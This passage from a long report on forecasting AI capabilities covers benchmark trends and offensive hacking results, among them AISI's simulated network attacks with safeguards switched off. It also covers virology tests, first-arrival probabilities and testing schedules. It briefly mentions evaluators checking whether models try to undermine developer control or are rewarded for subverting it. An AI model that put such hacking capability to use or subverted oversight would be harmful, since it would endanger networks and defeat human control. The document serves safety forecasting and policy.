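Converting the index into an estimate of working ability can introduce a large error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend in test results was therefore a poor guide to the companies' own research, but the ratios don't measure the error in the trend itself, because the companies measured messier work than METR's tasks.

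Pooled forecasts also work better when they predict the frontier rather than a named developer's progress. When Fable 5 came out, Google's best model was nearly 8 points behind it, but this had no effect on the frontier because OpenAI and Anthropic were still advancing. A forecast for Google alone would have needed to account for the gap.

Pooled forecasts also work better over short periods. If two developers' slopes differ by 3 points a year, their models' scores move apart by 1.5 points in six months, which is less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. After two years the difference is 6 points, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. Longer forecasts are also more likely to span a change in training methods. The 90% interval around Epoch AI's trend widens only from 8 points in June 2026 to 10 in January 2027, because it assumes the same straight line continues.

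Finally, pooled forecasts work only when competitors copy an advance quickly. Reasoning training spread in about six months, but other advances may be harder to copy. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for its base models' prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, on held-out code from the company's own software. The error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If competitors find the same improvements within months, a single curve can describe the new pace once it includes enough new models. If they don't, a pooled forecast will predict capabilities too late for OpenAI and too early for other developers.

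## What do recent gains in hacking and virology show?

In 2026, AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got better at hacking faster than expected from earlier trends, so one developer's training target is unlikely to explain the whole gain. In virology, the main evidence is one high test score from 2025, and there are too few comparable scores to fit a trend.

A result above the trend could come from a developer training for that skill, from a jump in general capability, or from a change in the test or the effort put into it. If a developer targeted hacking, its hacking scores should rise while its competitors' scores stay about the same. A jump in general capability should also raise the developer's scores on unrelated tests. A gain from a change in testing or effort should disappear when older models are given the same test and the same budget.

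### Mythos Preview and the hacking trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's ability, and Epoch AI collected the public evidence to check.

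Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI, using a modified form of its method for domain-specific scores. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, or using a known flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

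Epoch AI's data mix scores taken from developers' own documents with scores read off published charts. Models get one attempt at each task on some benchmarks and eight, twelve or sixteen on others. Scores on OpenAI's in-house tests come from the documents it publishes with its own models, so they can't be used to compare OpenAI directly with other developers.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the choice of tests. Scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models. Mythos Preview had almost no room to improve on Cybench, for example. The gap became visible on newer tests such as ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws.

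Comparisons also depend on which version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was tested. Some published comparisons used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger April version that Glasswing members received. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested two versions on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. Chance could easily produce that difference. Better evidence of improvement is that the later version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

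### Target, transfer or general jump?

Part of Mythos Preview's lead probably reflects general capability. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, had an ECI almost exactly on the general frontier trend. If Mythos Preview was already that capable in April, it was about two months ahead of the general trend, compared with seven months in hacking.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos fits the earlier trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since previous models, but that the renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break in the trend. Differences between Anthropic's own models fit this emphasis on size. On CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular built to test complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8, which came out later but belongs to a different family, succeeded in 16.6%. A single intercept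 for all Anthropic models would not capture this gap of 0.7 logits.

General capability leaves about five of the seven months unexplained. A training target for hacking at Anthropic could explain them, but OpenAI's models made a similar gain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in hacking, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the version in Epoch AI's general trend, was only one or two months ahead in general capability. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains weren't limited to one model family.

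Both companies may have trained for hacking, or hacking may have improved as a by-product of other training. Test scores alone can't show which happened. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos as a general-purpose model, and gentic.news reports AISI's warning that hacking ability is emerging from general gains in AI.

If Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general gains in coding, it is an example of transfer from a different training target, not of a developer training for the ability being forecast. DeepSeek's experiment with artificial agentic tasks showed this kind of transfer between related abilities, though not to hacking.

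If coding skill transfers to hacking, a forecaster who looks only for developers that train for hacking would miss those whose models gain the skill from training on code. A regression on general ECI would also predict hacking scores that are too low for developers that train heavily on code. The forecaster could add a model's software engineering score (SWE-ECI) as a second variable and check whether hacking scores track it more closely than they track general ECI. But SWE-ECI and general ECI are closely related, so the regression might not separate their effects.

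### Finding flaws

The size of Mythos Preview's gain is less clear for finding unknown flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the June figure at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

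These counts reflect both a model's ability and the effort spent using it. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

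A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and the same budget. The closest available is an Anthropic test that combines finding flaws with exploiting them. Mythos Preview made the software crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. The gap is again 0.7 logits, so Mythos Preview does seem better at this combined task, but by far less than the disclosure counts suggest. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

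### The Zero Energy test

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on the hardest, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, and gives these results:

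| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why only the newer models succeeded.

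The change from no successes to all successes makes the improvement look more sudden than it may have been. A model must complete a long series of steps to break into a network. Suppose there are 20 steps and the model must get every one right. It would succeed in about 1% of runs if it had an 80% chance at each step, and in 82% if it had a 99% chance. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, so the result can't show how many logits separate the two generations.

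Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores between 0% and 100%, which are easier to compare. FrontierCyber, one of the tests, requires models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
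| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

Neither model solved any challenge at FrontierCyber's highest level, "Elite". Irregular's scores show a large improvement in hacking, but many tasks remained unsolved.

GPT-6 Astra also improved in many other areas, with OpenAI announcing leading results in computer use, software engineering and science, and a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Yet its general ECI was 166, as the frontier trend predicted for September, and only about 4 points above that of GPT-5.5 Pro. If GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro, the hacking scores rose by about 0.2 to 0.6 logits per ECI point. By comparison, WeirdML scores rise by 0.08 logits per point and ARC-AGI scores by 0.21.

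This is weak evidence of a gain specific to hacking. Each ECI score is uncertain by about 3 points, so the true general gain could be as large as 8 points, in which case the hacking scores rose at an ordinary rate. The Zero Energy results can't show whether OpenAI differs from other developers, because all three models are OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

Some of GPT-6 Astra's other hacking results depend heavily on the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in one browser component, and the model may have learned about them in training. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions would help distinguish these explanations. If Astra's gain over Sol came from familiarity with the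 old flaws, it should be much smaller on the new ones.

A low score can mislead too. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws in the benchmark can be exploited in the way the test requires. If the figure is 65%, as Epoch AI assumed in its index, the model exploited about two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

OpenAI's safety policy has a hacking capability threshold called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

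GPT-5.6 Sol's Zero Energy results would have given forecasters nothing to extrapolate from in predicting this threshold, because a model that never succeeds could be one release or ten releases away from succeeding.

### Did published trends anticipate the result?

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for "a lot longer". AISI had been publishing its own trend, based on how long a hacking task takes a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

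AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months raises the forecast growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. AISI had underestimated the pace of hacking progress before Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which come from different developers, then exceeded the revised trend too. Giving each developer its own intercept would not have corrected a shared growth rate that was too low.

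Anthropic may still have been early. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that in February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump. A forecaster who noticed a developer-specific gain at that point might have expected Mythos Preview to be strong, but one release would not have shown whether the gain would continue or whether competitors would match it.

AISI's two estimates could not be used on their own to predict when models would be able to break into Zero Energy, a network AISI built after April. A forecaster would also have needed to know how long a human expert would take to do it. A new test can be out of date so soon because, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete roughly doubles in the five months AISI needed to build the network.

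Differences in token limits add to the uncertainty. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, for its February estimate. It usually allowed 100 million in the tests on The Last Ones whose results Epoch AI used. A model with forty times as many tokens may finish attacks that it would otherwise have to abandon, so a trend measured at the lower limit could understate what a well-funded attacker can do.

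### How far behind are open-weight models?

If hacking needed special training that only a few developers provided, others might take longer to catch up in hacking than in general capability. Comparing how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in each provides a rough check. The lag also matters for safety, because it determines how long a closed model's safeguards can delay misuse.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The best closed models had reached the same Cyber-ECI six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a general lag of about three months for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

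These two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different models, months and sets of benchmarks. Raschka also counted only publicly available closed models, while Epoch AI's hacking index includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Measuring from a restricted model makes the lag longer. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although neither Kimi nor the score it had to match had changed.

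Lags are safer to compare when the same organisation estimated them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on the general ECI since January, so its figures put them two or three months further behind in hacking. The extra delay isn't unique to hacking, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

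Other estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged the frontier by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Developers can train for public tests more easily, so a public index may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

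Even a short lag in months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Epoch AI's four-month general lag corresponded to 8 ECI points. At the frontier's longer-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had been improving by more than 20 points a year since autumn 2025.

GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview fairly quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. They didn't say it was as good as Mythos Preview.

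GLM-5.3's developer may also have targeted hacking in training. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce past software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Training for one kind of task would produce such uneven results. However, Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case a lead on it is weak evidence of greater ability.

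### Virology

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting complicated laboratory procedures. The blog post *AI and Biological Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of them correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and o3 outscored 94% of them on questions matched to their specialties.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. It asked how likely a human-caused biological catastrophe would be in a given year if AI matched a top-performing team of experts on this test. A catastrophe meant more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Under that assumption, the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.7%.

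According to the blog post, o3's score was probably high enough to match such a team, which would mean that a released model reached that level in 2025. But members of a team can pool their knowledge, so beating 94% of experts individually is not quite the same as matching a team. The test also doesn't measure what people can do in a laboratory with an AI model's help.

The survey's risk estimates are about how dangerous that level would be, not when it would arrive, so o3's score doesn't prove them wrong. The estimates also didn't come from a curve fitted to several developers' models, so if experts failed to expect the level so soon, pooling can't have caused the mistake. The experts may have underestimated AI progress as a whole, or they may have judged the typical developer correctly and overlooked OpenAI.

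Reports from other developers around the same time support the first explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the following month, it said it could no longer rule out the corresponding risk level. Two leading developers reached similar conclusions within weeks, as one would expect if progress were shared. An earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 had found no significant benefit for people with little or moderate skill, but Llama 3 was older and weaker, so the contrast doesn't show that Meta was neglecting biology.

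The companies' trials are also hard to compare. In Anthropic's trial, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on planning a biological attack. Anthropic had set its threshold for serious risk at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, so no model could have reached it unless the scale went above 100%.

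Familiarity with the format might explain part of o3's lead over the virologists, since AI models see far more multiple-choice questions than virologists do. The lead, 43.8% to 22.1%, is 1.0 logits. In the earlier planets example, trouble with lettered options lowered the scores of a developer's models by about the same amount. A version of the test with written answers would show how much of the lead remains.

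If OpenAI didn't train o3 for virology, the model's score is evidence of transfer between less similar fields than coding and hacking. If training like o1's, on mathematics and coding problems, improved laboratory troubleshooting, that would support the deep explanation of general capability, but one score isn't enough to establish the cause.

Forecasts for more advanced biological abilities have even less direct evidence behind them. The blog post predicted that by late 2026 AI would be able to help experts develop new biological weapons. It based this partly on extrapolating METR's time horizon for software tasks, which it called a very weak proxy. It projected that models would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by about April 2026 and 80% of the time by about December.

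Claude Opus 4.6 passed the first milestone early, in February 2026, but its 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the forecast had assumed a quarter. The forecast was therefore wrong about software, even leaving aside the harder question of how software skill relates to biology.

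## How can the first arrival of a dangerous capability be forecast?

Safety planners usually need to know the date of first arrival, when any developer first reaches a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a safety policy requires new precautions. The first arrival matters because someone could steal or misuse a single model that can break into well-protected networks, even if no other developer's model can do the same. The typical developer's date matters more for predicting how widely an ability will spread.

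The first developer to reach a dangerous capability can do so long before the average developer. Suppose five developers' arrival dates are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The earliest date then falls, on average, 14 months before the mean. If the dates have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because the developers use similar methods, the average gap is 7 months.

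### Combining the developers' chances

Let F_l(t) be the probability that developer l reaches the threshold by time t. No developer has reached it only if every one of them has failed to, so if their chances are independent,

P(some developer by t) = 1 − ∏(1 − F_l(t)),

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all developers. Suppose one developer has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold within a year and four others have 5% each. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95⁴, or 51%. The five chances average 12%. A forecaster who gave every developer that average would get 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%.

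Under independence, unequal chances always give a higher result than equal ones with the same mean. To see why, take two developers with chances m + d and m − d. The probability that both fail is

(1 − m − d)(1 − m + d) = (1 − m)² − d²,

which is largest when d is zero. With more developers, moving any two chances apart has the same effect, since the other factors don't change.

The difference between 51% and 47% is small, but it grows when the developers' chances are related. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers discover a training method that all five developers can use. With the method, the leading developer's chance is 70% and the others' are 9%. Without it, they are 10% and 1%. The averages are still 40% and 5%, but the probability of a first arrival within the year falls to 46%. The table compares this case with the extremes:

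| How the developers' chances are related | One at 40%, four at 5% | Five at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51% | 47% |
| Shared method (equal developers at 21% with it, 3% without) | 46% | 42% |
| Complete dependence | 40% | 12% |
| No two developers ever succeed in the same year | 60% | 60% |

Under complete dependence, the weaker developers succeed only when the strongest one does, so the chance that at least one succeeds is the strongest developer's 40%. If no two ever succeed together, the five chances add up to 60%. A forecaster who knows each developer's chance can therefore put the answer between 40% and 60% without knowing how the developers' successes are related. Knowing only the average narrows it to between 12% and 60%.

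Imitation speeds up the first arrival of a dangerous capability less than later arrivals, because competitors can't copy the capability until one developer has reached the threshold. It brings the first arrival forward only when developers copy the steps that lead to the capability. Reasoning training, which spread in about six months, was such a step for many later abilities.

### A forecasting procedure

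A forecaster can simulate the future many times and record when the capability first arrives in each run. F_l(t) is the share of runs in which developer l has reached the capability by time t. If all the developers in a run share the same general rate of progress, the simulation automatically includes the dependence this creates between their arrival times.

The simulation starts from a general trend, which requires dated index scores for the best models and a range of plausible growth rates. The range should be wide because the rate depends on whose models are in the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers,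 the figure was 1.4. Progress that used to take a year would take 6.3 months at the first rate and 8.6 months at the second. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The forecaster then gives each developer an offset from the common line on the dangerous ability, using a hierarchical model that lets the offsets change over time. This requires some scores on the ability and an assumption about how much developers differ. The simulation should still include a developer with no published scores, because that developer could be the first to reach the ability.

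These two steps assume that developers keep their present targets. Scenarios in which a developer begins to target the ability need three further inputs: how likely each developer is to do so, how much it would gain, and how quickly others would follow. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold within a year without the target and a 40% chance with it. If none adopts the target, the probability of a first arrival is 23%. The table shows what happens when each of them might:

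| Chance that each developer adopts the target | Probability of first arrival within a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 52% |

These figures assume that the developers decide independently. If either all five adopt the target or none do, a 10% chance of adoption gives 30% instead of 36%.

A forecaster has to estimate the chance that a developer will adopt a capability as a training target from indirect evidence, such as spending on training environments, job advertisements, specialised models and what customers will pay for. The forecaster could get a rough base rate by counting past cases in which a developer's scores on one ability suddenly rose well above its general level.

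A frontier trend can't replace this step because its inputs are dates and general scores, which contain no information about which ability a developer will pursue next. Its slope does reflect the effects of past training targets, so it accounts for new ones on average, provided developers keep adopting them at about the same rate.

Finally, the forecaster should test the procedure by hiding all of one developer's models, fitting it to the other developers' models, and predicting the hidden developer's scores and arrival dates. This requires dated scores on many abilities, since each threshold has only one first arrival. If the hidden developers' results fall outside the predicted 90% ranges much more than 10% of the time, the assumed spread between developers is too small. To test the target scenarios, the forecaster must also hide every developer's models released after the forecast date.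 Otherwise, later models from competitors that copied the target would reveal it.

### Unreleased models

This procedure uses data only from models that outsiders can test, so it may miss an earlier first arrival inside a company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the evidence is public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

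If companies release every model three months after they can first use it internally, a trend fitted to released models has the right slope, but the arrival dates it gives are three months late. If the delay grows, the slope is also too shallow. For example, if the delay rises from two months to six over two years, progress that took 24 months inside the company appears to take 28, and the public trend is about 14% too shallow.

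The delay may well grow. Mills describes a debate at both companies and among other researchers about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, public scores would stop rising even if progress continued. A forecaster who mistook this for a slowdown would predict later arrivals just when the public could no longer see the risk.

Internal models can also help distinguish a one-time jump from faster ongoing progress, which public scores often can't do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. With the internal models included, that explanation no longer fits, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

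Outsiders also can't see training plans, which would reveal a new target before any model's scores did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training details among the information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The company's alternative is to give selected evaluators access and let them publish their conclusions.

### Who can see inside the companies?

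Several outside groups gained such access in 2026:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models, including faster AI research |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
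| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training |

None of these assessments focuses mainly on which capabilities a developer is training for, but METR's work at Anthropic comes closest. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists what it could examine there, including training compute in each domain, scores of internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics. If the domains are narrow enough to separate out hacking tasks, a rise in the share of compute used for those tasks would be direct evidence that hacking is a training target.

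The public has seen little of this evidence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. According to METR, Anthropic said it required redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Details of training targets are an obvious example, because a competitor could copy them.

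At OpenAI, assessors might come across a training target while looking for something else. Under the company's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can receive source code and training data if their assessment requires them. But the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does include training, but it examines whether training rewards models for subverting control, not whether it improves their hacking.

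The terms also limit what assessors could publish about a target. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Critics told NPR that the access is much narrower than the "employee-like" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The NPR story, carried by MPR News as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), reports that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Conversations and internal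 messages may be more useful for learning about training plans than another model to test.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Tests at that stage can show what a model can do, but by then the training that produced those abilities is largely over, and the company may have been using the model internally for months.

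An evaluator with inside access could still improve public forecasts without revealing a training plan, by publishing only its estimate of the probability that the developer will cross a threshold within six months. Forecasting the first arrival requires such an estimate for every leading developer. METR is probably the best placed to provide them. It works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and those two companies, Google and Meta all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Confidentiality agreements might prevent METR from combining what it learns, but publishing one probability per company would avoid that problem.

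### How often do developers test?

A safety policy has to specify when to test for a dangerous ability as well as what to do about it. Early versions of the companies' policies set explicit intervals, partly in terms of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation:

| Policy | Interval between tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute |
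| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, measured by tests in the dangerous domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

A trigger based on total compute can miss a change in what a developer trains for. If a developer moves a tenth of its training from mathematics to hacking, its total compute stays the same, but its hacking scores may rise quickly. Anthropic's trigger was better suited to this case because it depended on tests in the dangerous domains.

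Two of these policies also included methods for anticipating future capabilities. Google DeepMind planned "early warning" tests, with a pass mark low enough that a model that passed might reach the threshold before the next round of tests. Anthropic planned informal forecasts of how much its results would improve with further training before the next full assessment. Both methods depend on knowing how fast the ability is growing, and that rate changes when a developer adopts a new training target.

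All three companies have since revised their policies. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in Anthropic's February and August 2026 Risk Reports. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk was very low but found its evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey, and METR recommended adding measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, so the crossing may have been detected late.

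OpenAI based its recent warning about hacking on an assessment of a particular model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says the company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical threshold and concluded after more tests that it did. This kind of warning is more reliable than extrapolation from older models, but it comes only once the new model exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model shortly before release come even later, when some of the worst risks may already have arisen during the company's internal use of the model.

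### What a late forecast does to a testing schedule

In the earlier two-developer example, the pooled forecast for developer B was 6.0 months, while B's own line reached the threshold in 2.3. Suppose B has just tested its latest model and its internal models then improve steadily along that line. The delay before anyone detects the crossing depends on the date of the next test:

| Rule for the next test | Month of test | Months above the threshold before the test |
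|---|---|---|
| Every six months, or on the forecast date | 6 | 3.7 |
| Every three months, or halfway to the forecast date | 3 | 0.7 |
| A third of the way to the forecast date | 2 | None |

To test before the crossing, B would need a safety margin of at least 3.7 months, or 62% of the forecast, so halving the forecast would not be enough.

The three-month schedule could also fail if a company used the pooled forecast to decide whether it might reach the threshold before its next test. The company would conclude that it had three months to spare and see no reason to begin its precautions. If better security took four months to install, the company would plan to start in month 2 and finish in month 6. It would then be exposed for the same 3.7 months, unless the test in month 3 led it to hurry. Even if the company knew the correct date and started immediately, it would finish 1.7 months late,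 so it would also have to slow its training or restrict the model.

Evaluators working inside a developer face the same constraint. METR's assessment at Anthropic took just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and B would have crossed the threshold after about ten weeks.

### Are forecasts for each developer too noisy?

Forecasts for individual developers may be too uncertain for policymakers to use. Most developers have only a few scored models, the spread between developers is hard to estimate, and the chance that a developer will adopt a new training target is partly guesswork. METR's tests of its time-horizon method favoured one shared slope over a separate slope for each model. A forecaster who can freely choose the offsets and scenarios could also justify almost any date.

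Backtests will not settle the smaller disagreements between forecasts. If the true probability of a first arrival within a year is 51%, a forecaster would need about 2,600 independent cases to show reliably that 51% is a better forecast than 47%. About 50 would be enough to distinguish 40% from 12%, the two answers under complete dependence. Even 50 independent cases may be hard to find, because the same few developers appear in every case.

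The objection is a convincing reason not to publish a precise date for a named developer, and not to give each developer its own slope just because the slopes might differ. It is a weaker reason to leave differences between developers out of a first-arrival forecast. A pooled forecast has a narrower range only because it assumes that developers don't differ. A hierarchical model can keep slopes close together and still allow for one developer being well ahead.

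Some decisions don't require a precise probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer will cross a threshold before its next scheduled test, and that, if it does, an extra test now would prevent an average of 1.5 months of undetected capability. The extra test then prevents 0.3 months on average, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a month of undetected capability is worth more than the cost of about 3.3 tests. If the true chance is only 10%, the break-even point is about 6.7 tests. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, avoiding a month of exposure is probably worth far more than either amount, so a forecast error of this size wouldn't change the decision.

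Delaying a release or stopping a training run costs much more than a test, and an error of this size could change the decision to do either. A noisy forecast is therefore a good reason to test a developer's models earlier and more often, but more expensive measures should usually wait for the test results. The exception is a precaution that would take too long to put in place after a test result, such as the four months of security work in B's case.
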